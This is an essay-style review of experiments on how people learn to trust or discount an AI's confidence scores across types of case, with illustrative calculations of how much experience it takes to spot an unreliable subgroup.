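Li and Steyvers expected learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing, and some evidence supports this. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants debated questions with a language model. When participants got no feedback, a model that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded them as often as one that had been right four times in a row. In the last rounds without feedback, models changed the minds of 89% of participants who had been unsure and 44% of those who had been confident.

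Other experiments had more encouraging results. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) reports that, even without feedback, people doing a visual task learned how accurate their advisers were and how well the advisers' confidence matched that accuracy. Steyvers and Kumar write in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2024) that people can do this by judging the adviser on cases where they are confident of their own answer. Results may differ between experiments because a persuasive argument can change the person's own answer, which then no longer provides an independent check on the adviser.

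Users can check an AI against their own knowledge only in cases they know something about. If the AI's confidence is unreliable on the same types of case that users find difficult, they will have little to check it against. A doctor might notice misleading scores in their own specialty but not in an unfamiliar one, where they need the score most.

### A separate b and w for each type of case

A single b and w cannot represent a score that works on type A and fails on type B. The obvious extension of Li and Steyvers' model gives each type k its own pair:

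logit(v) = b_k + w_k × logit(c)

After each case, the learner updates only the pair for that type. Everything that follows from this extension is derived, not found by experiment.

A learner with only one pair would settle on beliefs that match the AI's accuracy averaged over both types. Suppose the AI shows only two scores, .9 and .1, each equally often within each type. On type A the scores are accurate, so b is 0 and w is 1. The table shows where this learner would end up after a long, well-mixed series of cases if the learning rates are small and equal.

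| Type B | True w on type B | Learner's single w | Accuracy the learner expects at .9 | True accuracy at .9 on type B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakens the score | .39 | .63 | .80 | .70 |
| Cancels it | 0 | .39 | .70 | .50 |
| Cancels it, but is only a fifth of cases | 0 | .69 | .82 | .50 |
| Reverses it | −1 | 0 | .50 | .10 |

The learner trusts the score too much on type B in every row, especially when failures are rarer. The learner also trusts the score too little on type A, where an answer shown at .9 is right 90% of the time. In the last row, the learner has the same flat belief as the non-learners in the reversed condition, despite having learned as well as a single pair allows.

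A large learning rate can also make a learner overreact to a single error. Suppose a learner with b at 0 and w at 1 sees a wrong answer shown with .9 confidence. If the learning rate for w is .50, as it was for successful learners in the reversed condition after wrong answers, this error lowers w to about 0. Such fast learning suited that experiment because outcomes were highly informative. But in the four-cell example, one in ten high-confidence answers on type A is wrong by chance, so a learner who reacted this strongly would keep abandoning a useful score.

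A fast single-pair learner could also appear to have learned the interaction when cases come in batches. It would trust the score after a run of typed invoices and stop trusting it after a run of handwritten ones. But it would only be adjusting to the latest batch, so it would start each new one with the wrong beliefs.

### When confidence fails on one type of question

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence on whether people distinguish between types of case when judging an AI's confidence. Participants saw 60 made-up questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and confidence. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then saw the outcome. The AI was normally right 70% of the time, with confidence between 45% and 85% on right answers and between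 20% and 55% on wrong ones.

In the first experiment, one group saw ten normal questions, then five on which the AI was wrong but 70% to 100% confident, and then 45 more normal ones. Their bets averaged about 5 cents, compared with 7 cents for a group that saw only normal questions, and the participants were right about the AI 78% of the time instead of 89%. Five correct answers with low confidence had a smaller effect. In a follow-up, a single confident error lowered bets by 0.5 cents, which could have been due to chance, while three errors lowered them by 0.8 cents and five by 1.4 cents.

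Dhuliawala and colleagues then labelled each question as trivia or maths, and confined the confident errors to one of the two. Average bets fell by .94 cents on the affected type and .53 cents on the other, both statistically significant drops. Participants therefore became less trusting even on questions where the score had never failed. They did distinguish the types to some extent, betting an average of 5.0 cents on the affected type afterwards and 5.4 cents on the other.

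The drop on the unaffected type was about 56% as large as the drop on the affected type. Suppose the two types are equally common, and each case changes a user's beliefs about the other type 56% as much as their beliefs about its own type. The user would still eventually learn the difference between the types, but only about 28% as fast as they learned the average (.44 divided by 1.56). This rough derivation treats bets as a direct measure of belief, but it shows how spillover could delay learning an interaction without preventing it.

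The experiment did not test whether people can learn a lasting interaction. The confident errors came in a short burst, after which the score was equally reliable for trivia and maths, so a perfectly informed participant would then have bet the same on both. The average bet also can't show which belief changed. Since participants bet on their own decision, they could bet heavily that a low-confidence answer was wrong. A smaller average bet could mean that they trusted the AI less at every score, thought the score was less informative, or had become more cautious.

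People can carry a general impression of an AI from one case to the next even when its confidence score is reliable throughout. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had doctors diagnose 30 synthetic patients with help from a simulated AI whose confidence was well calibrated. After each patient, the doctors learned the correct diagnosis and rated their overall trust in the AI. When doctors initially disagreed with the AI and it was wrong, they switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% otherwise. When they disagreed and it was right, they refused to switch 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Trust may not have caused all of these differences, since doctors with high and low trust could differ in other ways. The patients had eleven different conditions, but the doctors rated only their overall trust, so the ratings cannot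 show whether they trusted the AI more on some conditions than others.

### Expectations about different subjects

People may already interpret the same statement of confidence differently depending on the subject. In *Rel-A.I* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues showed people questions with the start of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", but not the answer itself. Participants chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up later. They relied on it more for maths than for law, however confident the wording was:

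| Wording | College maths | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 90.1% | 83.3% |
| Moderately certain | 58.5% | 49.6% |
| Uncertain | 14.6% | 7.3% |

In log-odds, reliance was between .4 and .8 higher for maths than for law at each level of confidence. The difference in reliance between certain and uncertain wording was almost the same in both subjects, at 4.0 for maths and 4.1 for law. People therefore seem to have started with different values of b for the two subjects but much the same w, meaning that they expected the AI to be better at maths but didn't expect its confidence to be more informative there. The experiment did not vary the AI's actual reliability by subject, so it cannot show whether feedback would have changed these expectations.

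In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) found that people can keep a false belief about types of case despite a good deal of feedback. In their first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and the other half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both.

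The physicians had come to believe in a nonexistent interaction between the label and the drug's effect. A label is not a confidence score, but AI users could make a similar mistake if someone led them to expect that a score was less reliable on certain cases. Users could also limit their own evidence, since someone who never accepts or checks an AI's answers on a type of case they distrust won't find out whether the score is reliable there.

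### The user's own evidence

A user's own confidence can also change what an AI's score means. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025), people played 24 rounds of a card game. In each round, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. The player then saw an AI's probability that the card was red and could change the guess.

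The AI's probabilities were perfectly calibrated overall. But in one group, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez biased the sample so that, at a given AI probability, the more red cards a player saw, the fewer the pile tended to hold. The AI's probability of red was therefore too high when the player felt sure of red and too low when the player doubted it. When their first guess was poor, players in this group switched to the better colour at least 15 percentage points less often than players in two other groups. Adjusting the AI's probabilities for each level of player confidence improved the final guesses by about 2 points.

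This is closer to a difference in b than in w, because the AI's probability was still informative but needed shifting up or down. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez suggest that players in the two better-performing groups could eventually learn when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI, but did not test longer play.

A later theoretical paper, *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026), explains why such learning can involve large losses. It considers a person who sees the true outcome after every decision, and it measures regret, the total value lost compared with always making the best decision. With H levels of the person's confidence, B levels of the AI's, and T decisions, the worst-case expected regret grows at least as fast as √(H × B × T). If the outcome always becomes more likely as either confidence rises,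 the person only has to learn one cut-off for each level of their own confidence. The bound then becomes √(H × T × log T), which does not depend on B.

In the lower bound, the person's confidence is just a set of labels, so the same reasoning should apply to visible types of case. With two types and eleven possible scores, a user who assumes nothing has 22 combinations to learn, while one who assumes that higher scores always mean higher accuracy has only two cut-offs to learn. When that assumption is true, the user needs much less experience, but a user who never questions it cannot discover that higher scores sometimes mean lower accuracy.

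### Advisers whose confidence differs in value

*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest existing test of a confidence score that varies in how informative it is. Across two experiments, 89 participants judged which way dots were moving and stated their confidence. They then saw an artificial adviser's judgment and confidence, made a final decision and learned the correct direction. Each participant worked with seven advisers, one at a time, for 54 trials each.

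The correlation between confidence and accuracy was about .7 for one of the advisers and about 0 for another. Both had the same average accuracy and average confidence as the participant. The best strategy was therefore to use the first adviser's confidence when deciding how far to follow each judgment, and to ignore the second adviser's confidence.

Participants adapted to the differences among the seven advisers, which generally helped them. But Zonca and colleagues report that people did not consistently use what they knew about an adviser's general qualities to adjust correctly on individual trials, even in the second experiment, where they received descriptions of the advisers. As with the flu students, people may therefore know more than their choices show.

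The adviser in this experiment corresponds to case type in the four-cell example, but participants met only one adviser in each block and knew when the adviser changed. Someone with a single b and w could therefore have coped by relearning them in every block. A person using one AI system on mixed cases has to remember several relations and choose the right one for each case.

### The missing experiment

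No published experiment appears to have fully crossed confidence with case type while giving people feedback. In such an experiment, participants would see a mix of two visibly different types of case, with a confidence score that is informative for only one type, and would learn after each case whether the AI was right. It is therefore an open question whether people can learn from ordinary experience that an AI's confidence is informative only for some cases.

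Li and Steyvers' task would need only small changes to test this. The dots could be large in half of the animations and small in the rest, with the AI right on half of each type but its confidence informative only for large dots. With the probabilities in the four-cell example, and assuming that people match probabilities, the possible kinds of learner would respond quite differently to high-confidence answers:

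| Learner | Accepts on the informative type | Accepts on the uninformative type |
|---|---|---|
| One b and w for all cases | 70% | 70% |
| A separate b and w for each type | 90% | 50% |
| Weights like those of the flu students when size modified colour | 75% | 67% |

Participants would also need to be able to check an answer for a small penalty. Otherwise, as in the flu experiments, learning the interaction would not raise the best score they could achieve. Showing some participants the two types in separate blocks would help show whether they had stored two relations or kept relearning one. After a switch back to a familiar type, participants who had stored both relations would respond correctly to the first case, while those relearning would need several cases to adjust.

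## Whether people learn which kinds of case an AI gets wrong

To trust a confidence score on typed invoices but discount it on handwritten ones, users first have to connect the AI's reliability with something they can see in the case. Several experiments test this step on its own. Participants see no confidence score and have to learn from experience which kinds of case the AI tends to get wrong. In the log-odds equation, they have to learn a separate b (baseline trust) for each kind of case, and there is no w to learn.

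In a 2004 review of trust in automation, John Lee and Katrina See called trust specific when it attaches to a particular function of a system instead of the whole system. For example, a pilot might trust an autopilot to hold altitude but not to land. Trust can also be specific in time, when it follows changes in what the system can do from one situation to the next. A user with unspecific trust applies a single opinion of the AI to every case, and that opinion may be right on average but wrong for a particular kind of case, such as handwritten invoices.

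### Learning that small circles fail

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether people can learn an AI's error boundary, the rule that separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. Online workers checked objects on an imaginary assembly line for defects, and a simulated AI called Marvin gave advice on each object. Workers could accept Marvin's advice or press a "compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. Workers got feedback after every choice. Defects were assigned at random, so workers could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

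One worker's record shows how this could happen. She could see three features of each object, and Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. After losing money on a small red circle, she began to refuse Marvin's advice on small red circles but kept accepting it on small blue ones. After further losses, she refused it on those too. She mistakenly accepted it once more on a small red circle, and from then on she refused it on all small circles. She made most of her mistakes before round 45, about halfway through. Other workers also improved, and their average earnings moved towards those of someone who knew the rule from the start.

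The rule "small circles fail" contains a cue interaction, because shape matters only when the object is small. If the four combinations of size and shape are equally common, the linear model from the first section gives size, shape and their interaction a weight of .25 each. A learner who only added up the two features would end up with these estimates:

| Object | Marvin's accuracy | Additive learner's estimate |
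|---|---|---|
| Small circle | 0 | .25 |
| Small square | 1 | .75 |
| Large circle | 1 | .75 |
| Large square | 1 | 1.25 |

With these payoffs, accepting Marvin's advice is worthwhile only if it is more than 80% likely to be right, so the additive learner would refuse good advice on small squares and large circles. Bansal and colleagues describe a similar error, in which a worker believes that Marvin is wrong about all small shapes. The worker in their example made the opposite mistake by starting with a rule that was too narrow. This worker seems to have remembered whole cases rather than added up cues, although one record isn't enough to be sure.

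These workers learned an interaction much better than the flu students did. One likely reason is that Marvin's failures always followed the rule, while the flu symptoms were at most 90% reliable.

### Rules with more parts

Workers scored lower when the rule for the AI's errors had two parts, such as "the AI is wrong about red squares and small circles", than when it had one, such as "the AI is wrong about red squares". Bansal and colleagues varied the features in the rule from worker to worker, so a particularly noticeable colour or shape is unlikely to explain the difference.

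In the two-part example, colour decides the outcome for squares and size decides it for circles, so shape is a configural indicator, like size in one of the flu conditions. The flu students used interactions more when they had an indicator, but Marvin's users did worse with one. The two experiments measured different things, and they also differed in how much an indicator could improve performance. It raised the flu students' best possible score, whereas a worker who knew Marvin's rule could avoid every error whether the rule had one part or two. This fits the explanation that the flu students used the indicator because doing so could raise their scores.

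The lower scores may be only partly due to the rule being harder to understand. Bansal and colleagues conclude that equally accurate systems can lead to different team performance. If they kept Marvin's accuracy the same here, each part of a two-part rule came up about half as often as a one-part rule, so workers saw fewer examples of each part. If they did not, Marvin probably failed more often under the two-part rule, so workers could earn less.

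Workers generally did worse when more features were visible, even though the extra features were unrelated to Marvin's errors. Castellan found the same effect of irrelevant cues in his early experiment. For a given number of visible features, workers did better when a one-part rule named more of them, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the errors being more specific. A more specific rule could also cover fewer objects, in which case Marvin would have been right more often and workers could have earned more.

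### When errors fall on both sides of the rule

Bansal and colleagues then made the rule less reliable. In two conditions, Marvin was wrong on 85% or 70% of the objects that fit the rule (the failure region) and right on all the others. In another, it was wrong on 85% of the objects inside the region and 15% of those outside. The share of workers who chose the best action rose over time towards 100% when all errors fell inside the region, but stayed close to 50% when some fell outside it.

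It is tempting to conclude that people cannot learn an error boundary when there is noise on both sides. But adding errors outside the region also changed how much workers could gain by accepting Marvin's advice there:

| Error rate inside / outside the region | Average value of accepting inside | Average value of accepting outside |
|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | −16 cents | 4 cents |
| 85% / 0% | −13 cents | 4 cents |
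| 70% / 0% | −10 cents | 4 cents |
| 85% / 15% | −13 cents | 1 cent |

The last figure is .85 × 4 − .15 × 16 = 1 cent. A worker who knew the rule perfectly might reasonably decline that bet. If they minded losing a cent one and a half times as much as they enjoyed gaining one, they would prefer to compute every time. They would then appear not to have learned the rule, because the best action outside the region was to accept.

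An average near 50% is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose a quarter of the objects were inside the region and every worker had learned the rule, so all of them refused Marvin's advice there. If a third of them accepted it outside the region, the average would be 50%. Workers who had learned nothing and guessed would also average 50%.

Workers in this condition also had to learn more than where the boundary lay. To know that accepting was worthwhile outside the region, they had to tell 85% accuracy from the break-even point of 80%. A worker would need to see about 200 objects from outside the region for the observed accuracy to be two standard errors above 80%, and probably no one saw that many.

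Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each condition and dropped those whose performance was in the bottom quarter, to exclude people who were not trying. Some of those dropped may have tried and failed to learn, so the rise towards 100% probably overstates how well people in general would do.

In the two-sided condition, the workers who remained after the exclusion still did poorly, which makes the difficulty look more serious. But if Bansal and colleagues ranked workers by earnings, they may have removed some good learners who were unlucky. A worker who accepted Marvin's advice on 80 objects outside the region would gain 80 cents on average, but would have nearly a one in ten chance of losing money. A worker who always computed would finish on exactly zero. Dropping the lowest earners could therefore leave a more cautious group than the one they hired.

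The experiment shows that when errors occurred both inside and outside the region, people became much worse at choosing when to rely on Marvin, under payoffs that punished mistakes heavily. Researchers could test whether people had learned the rule by offering them a small reward to predict Marvin's errors. Another option would be to set gains and losses both at 4 cents. Accepting Marvin's recommendation would then be worth 2.8 cents on average outside the region and −2.8 cents inside it, so workers who knew the rule would have good reason to use it in both cases.

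Bansal and colleagues also report that when Marvin was wrong on 70% of objects inside the region, there were more rounds in which it was right but fewer than half of workers trusted it. They see this as a sign that noise makes learning harder. However, Marvin was right on the other 30% of objects inside the region, and a worker who knew the rule would still have refused its advice on those. Some of these rounds may therefore show that workers had learned the rule.

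### How clear-cut real failures are

The two-sided condition matters because real AI systems seldom fail on every case of one kind and succeed on all the rest. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) grouped 4,900 school maths problems by the skill each required and looked for skills on which a language model was wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-4o had one such skill, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo had five, which accounted for 37.6%. Most of each model's errors were therefore on skills where it was usually right.

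One exception is a skill that Stringham and colleagues left out of this analysis because accuracy on it was 0%, a failure as clear-cut as Marvin's. Both models are also now old, and newer ones may fail on different problems. The results also depend on how the problems are grouped, since errors that look scattered across school skills might closely follow some other feature.

Almost 90% of GPT-4o's errors fall outside its one weak skill, so a user who learned to avoid that skill would still encounter them. Learning where an AI fails is useful in such a case, but it leaves many errors for a confidence score to flag.

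### Learning an AI's strengths by topic

Workers in Bansal and colleagues' experiments had to discover which features mattered, whereas *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) made the types of case obvious. Its 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions, with four sets each on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of either an AI or another person. Two thirds of the participants then saw the actual scores, and about 68 of them were judging an AI.

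Participants who got no feedback expected the AI to score 3.0 points higher than themselves on average, and another person to score 0.8 points higher. Those with feedback adjusted quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. By the end, they still rated the more accurate AI about 0.6 points above an equally accurate person.

People's trust was only partly specific to topics. Kelly and colleagues fitted one model in which people see a single general ability in the AI and another in which they see a separate ability for each topic. The separate-ability model better predicted participants' later estimates of the AI's scores, typically assigning about 18% probability to the estimate a person gave, compared with 16% for the single-ability model. (Guessing evenly among the 13 possible scores would give under 8%.) But even in the last round, the estimates for different topics were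 much closer together than the AI's actual scores, and seemed to be pulled towards its overall average.

The clearest sign of spillover came from people judging the less accurate AI, whose estimates fell by similar amounts in all four topics after the first round. On average, they had already been underestimating the AI on maths and video games, so their estimates for those topics became less accurate. Dhuliawala and colleagues found similar spillover between trivia and maths.

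Some of the pull towards the average was reasonable, because participants had seen only three earlier scores on a topic when they made their last estimate for it. If an AI gets half of all questions right, chance alone makes the average of three scores miss the AI's true level on that topic by about one point. If the AI's true level on a topic also typically differs from its overall average by one point, the best estimate is halfway between the overall average and the average of the three scores. A person who relied entirely on the three scores would have more specific trust but make larger errors.

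Kelly and colleagues also found that people expected an AI's abilities to vary less between topics than another person's, even after feedback. This expectation was wrong in the experiment, where the AIs' and people's scores varied between topics in similar ways. But Kelly and colleagues had chosen language models separately for each topic to match the human players' accuracy, so participants who thought they were judging one system could have been judging several. The experiment therefore can't show whether the same expectation would be wrong for a single AI.

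If people do see an AI as having one general level of intelligence, they will probably be slow to learn that its confidence is less reliable for some types of case. This is an inference, because Kelly and colleagues asked about accuracy and showed no confidence scores.

### Not knowing what kind of error the AI makes

Experienced users can also fail to notice that an AI makes one kind of error more often than another. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) recruited 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's research by judging whether blood is flowing or stalled in a vessel of a mouse's brain. The players judged 40 videos with advice from a simulated AI and saw the right answer after each one. They then judged another 40 with advice but no feedback.

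The AI was right on 30 of every 40 videos. For one group of players, it made equal numbers of errors on flowing and stalled vessels. For a second group, nine of its ten errors were missed stalls, and for a third, nine were false alarms. Afterwards, 72% of players disagreed or were unsure that they knew what types of error the AI was making.

In a separate question, players said whether the AI made more errors on stalled vessels, more on flowing vessels, or equal numbers on both. Most answered "equal", which was correct for those with the balanced AI. Of the 33 who answered in the other two groups, 21 chose "equal", 9 chose the correct vessel type and 3 chose the wrong one. A few players may have noticed the pattern, but a split of 9 to 3 could easily be due to chance.

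The question may also have missed some useful knowledge, because it asked about the true state of the vessel, which players didn't know when they had to decide. They could see the AI's advice, and the reliability of that advice depended on what it was:

| AI | "Flowing" was right | "Stalled" was right |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 15 of 20 times | 15 of 20 times |
| Mostly missed stalls | 19 of 28 times | 11 of 12 times |
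| Mostly false alarms | 11 of 12 times | 19 of 28 times |

A player using the AI that mostly missed stalls could therefore learn that a "stalled" recommendation deserved attention without ever thinking about where the errors fell. Two players with this AI wrote that when it recommended "stalled", they rechecked the video for a stall, and one of them said this often revealed one they had missed. A player who took "errors on stalled vessels" to mean errors in the AI's "stalled" recommendations would also have given the opposite answer to the one Inkpen and colleagues counted as correct.

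Players' decisions don't show whether they learned which kinds of case the AI got wrong, either. They went along with about half of the AI's errors when these were mostly missed stalls, but only about a third when they were mostly false alarms. Players may have learned to doubt the false alarms, but they would have found these easier to catch anyway, because before they had any help from the AI, they had correctly identified about 75% of flowing vessels and 57% of stalled ones.

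### From one answer to other cases

People also form expectations about types of case they have never seen the AI handle. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how they do this. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 such judgments, with questions from 79 tasks.

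For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate at all. This can be consistent with the spillover that Kelly and colleagues found, because one answer is much weaker evidence than a score on 12 questions. People in their experiment also judged the same AI repeatedly, which gave them time to form a general impression of it.

When people did revise their estimates, they did so fairly consistently. Vafa and colleagues trained several models to predict when a revision would occur. A model given only whether the first answer was right had an AUROC of .60, and adding whether the two questions came from the same task raised it to .69. A language model given both questions reached .81. So people must have been using something in the questions beyond the task they came from.

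Difficulty seems to be one of the cues people use to judge which questions an AI will get wrong. The language model predicted that people would be more likely to revise their expectations for a hard chemistry question after seeing the AI get a simple question about colour wrong, but that seeing it get the colour question right would change little. Across many pairs of questions, the predicted chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. According to *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), Dreyfuss and Raux found that people judge an AI by what humans find difficult, even when this does not apply to it.

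These assumptions can mislead people. Participants who saw the language model Llama 2 correctly work out a figure in economics became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic question wrong. In another example, the model correctly tracked football players swapping positions in one problem but failed on a second problem with almost the same wording. A user could hardly have predicted that failure from the topic or the apparent difficulty.

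Vafa and colleagues also report that more capable models can do worse than less capable ones when mistakes are serious, because people become overconfident in them. They scored eight models at several thresholds, where a threshold of 90% represents a user who relies on the AI only when at least 90% sure it will be right. (Marvin's payoffs imply a threshold of 80%.) GPT-4 had the best score at 50% and the worst at 99%.

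However, the result at 99% is weak evidence about real use. The scores ranged only from .379 to .392 and came from 500 sampled pairs of questions for each AI. They were also based on beliefs the language model predicted, so nobody chose when to rely on GPT-4. At such a high threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions the AI got wrong. All eight scores imply that people who had seen a single answer would have put the chance of a correct answer to those questions at a little over 60%, and would have had little idea where any of the models would fail.

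Stringham and colleagues ran a small test of what people expect before they have learned about a particular AI. They asked 20 people, mainly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whether they would use GPT-3.5 Turbo for various questions. Participants correctly anticipated its failures 60% of the time in elementary maths but only 13% of the time for questions about global facts. There were only a few questions on each subject, and participants could also answer that they were uncertain, so 50% is not the chance level. Still, a user who starts out expecting failures in maths will probably look for them there and may take longer to notice them elsewhere.

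Some users test an AI to find out what it can do. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) reports that some people chose their role on seemingly obvious moves to see how their AI partner responded. Checking for basic competence this way takes little effort. But if people wrongly assume that an AI that handles easy cases will fail only on hard ones, they will not discover their mistake by testing it on easy cases.

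### Errors on easy and hard tasks

Most of these experiments used simulated AIs or language models that are now several years old. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human-factors paper, notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors. The methods also vary widely. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reviews 88 studies of what users believe about AI systems and finds that researchers use the idea of a mental model in many ways. Bansal and colleagues inferred beliefs from choices, Kelly and colleagues asked for estimates, and Inkpen and colleagues used a questionnaire. A person could therefore seem to know an AI's weaknesses on one measure but not on another.

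Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested 577 people with a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Each participant first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

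The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool had kept succeeding at the same rates, its average value would have dropped from 45 cents to 25, much more than the bids did. However, participants wrote their own instructions for the new diagrams and may have thought that success depended partly on those instructions.

Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to deter people more than failures on complex ones, because failures on simple diagrams are surprising. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people may tolerate an AI with unusual weaknesses as long as the pattern is clear to them.

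An average bid cannot show whether people learned the pattern, though. A participant who has learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid low on those and high on complex ones, and a participant who has learned that it fails on complex diagrams should do the reverse. If the new diagrams include equal numbers of each kind, the two participants' average bids will be the same. The null result is therefore expected whether everyone learned the pattern perfectly or nobody noticed it.

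Comparing bids on simple and complex diagrams within each group would separate these possibilities. Participants also predicted whether each of the first ten attempts would succeed, and earned 10 cents for each correct prediction. Those predictions could show whether people learned to expect failures on the right kind of diagram. Anthis and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers may be able to check this without running a new experiment.

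## How much experience it would take to find an unreliable subgroup

Participants in most of these experiments judged dozens or hundreds of cases and were told the right answer after each one. People who use an AI at work usually learn only some of the answers, and the cases that would reveal a weakness may be rare. A calculation for an ideal observer, who remembers every outcome and weighs it correctly, shows roughly how long it would take at best to find an unreliable subgroup. The rates are invented for illustration and don't describe any real system.

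### What one outcome is worth

The invoice reader is right about only 60% of the handwritten invoices on which it shows 90% confidence. Suppose a clerk doesn't know this and wants to find out whether its accuracy on these invoices is 90% or 60%. A wrong answer is four times as likely at 60% accuracy as at 90% (.4 against .1), so each error quadruples the odds that the accuracy is 60%. A right answer is 1.5 times as likely at 90% accuracy as at 60% (.9 against .6), so each one divides those odds by 1.5.

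In natural logarithms, an error adds 1.39 to the log-odds and a right answer subtracts .41. If the true accuracy is 60%, the average gain per outcome is

.4 × 1.39 − .6 × .41 = .31

A clerk who starts at even odds needs the log odds to rise by ln 20, or about 3.0, to reach 20 to 1. That takes about 10 outcomes.

Luck makes a big difference with so few outcomes. After exactly ten, the clerk reaches 20 to 1 only if at least four were errors, which has a 62% chance. After 30 outcomes, the chance of reaching 20 to 1 is about 90%. A smaller gap in accuracy takes more outcomes to detect. If the AI is right on 80% of handwritten invoices instead of 60%, each outcome gives only .044 units of evidence, and the clerk needs about 67 outcomes.

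These outcomes show only that 90% is too high for handwritten invoices. In the log-odds equation, a lower b (overall trust) or a lower w (how much the score conveys) could explain this. If w is still 1, answers on handwritten invoices shown at 60% confidence are right 20% of the time. If w is 0, they are right 60% of the time, the same as those shown at 90%. The clerk needs another eight or nine outcomes, all from handwritten invoices with answers shown at 60%, to favor one explanation over the other by 20 to 1.

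### From outcomes to working days

Suppose the clerk sees ten high-confidence answers a day, a fifth of them on handwritten invoices, and eventually learns the right answer for a quarter. The clerk then learns the right answer for one handwritten invoice every two days, and needs about 19 working days to learn ten. If handwritten invoices are only 1% of the high-confidence cases, the clerk learns one every 40 days and needs about 385 working days, or roughly a year and a half, to learn ten.

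This clerk already suspected handwriting, but someone without that suspicion has to consider many possible groups. Ten visible features with two values each define 20 groups by a single value and 180 by a pair of values, or 200 in all. If one of these groups is unreliable and all are equally plausible, the starting odds for any one group are about 1 to 200. The evidence needed rises to ln(20 × 200), or 8.3, which takes about 27 outcomes from the unreliable group.

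| Accuracy in the group, and what the clerk suspects | Outcomes needed | Days if the group is a fifth of cases | Days if it is 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, suspects this group | 10 | 19 | 385 |
| 60%, could be any of 200 groups | 27 | 53 | 1,070 |
| 80%, suspects this group | 67 | 135 | 2,700 |
| 80%, could be any of 200 groups | 187 | 374 | 7,470 |

Having 200 candidate groups adds little to the evidence needed, because that evidence grows only with the logarithm of their number, as in the bound that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved. A group that is 20 times rarer takes 20 times as long to find. The figures for 200 candidates are somewhat optimistic because the groups overlap. For example, a clerk who has noticed errors on handwritten foreign invoices needs more cases to tell whether the handwriting, the currency or the combination is responsible.

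A clerk who settles for less evidence will often pick the wrong group as unreliable. If the AI were 90% accurate in all 200 groups and the clerk saw ten outcomes from each, we would expect two or three groups to show four or more errors by chance.

The clerk could also go a long time without seeing any sign of trouble. In the 1% case, the clerk gets 1,000 high-confidence answers in 100 working days. About ten of these are in the group, and about four of those ten are wrong. On average, the clerk hears about one of the four errors, and there is a 37% chance of hearing about none.

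The number of errors the clerk accepts before reaching 20 to 1 doesn't depend on how rare the group is. In both cases, a clerk who suspects handwriting has to see about 39 handwritten invoices to learn ten outcomes, and the AI will have got about 15 of them wrong. When the group is rare, those errors are spread over a year and a half instead of a month. That is a reason to worry less about rare groups, unless a single error can do serious harm.

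People would almost certainly need longer than the ideal observer. Few could keep accurate tallies for 200 groups, and the students in the flu experiments still underused interactions after 400 patients, even though they had seen every diagnosis.

### When nobody confirms the answer

People may learn the right answer less than a quarter of the time. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* gives several reasons why people using a language model might never learn it. People mostly ask about things they don't already know, which makes errors hard for them to notice. The results of financial or dietary advice arrive late, and a failed job application could have many causes. Some historical and personal questions never get a definite answer.

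The experiments in that paper tested how much this matters. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, half of them about physics, and then discussed five of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four, the model was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants switched to the model's answer on that question.

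| | Model had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback, participant unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| No feedback, participant unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Feedback, participant sure and correct | 67% | not tested | 21% |
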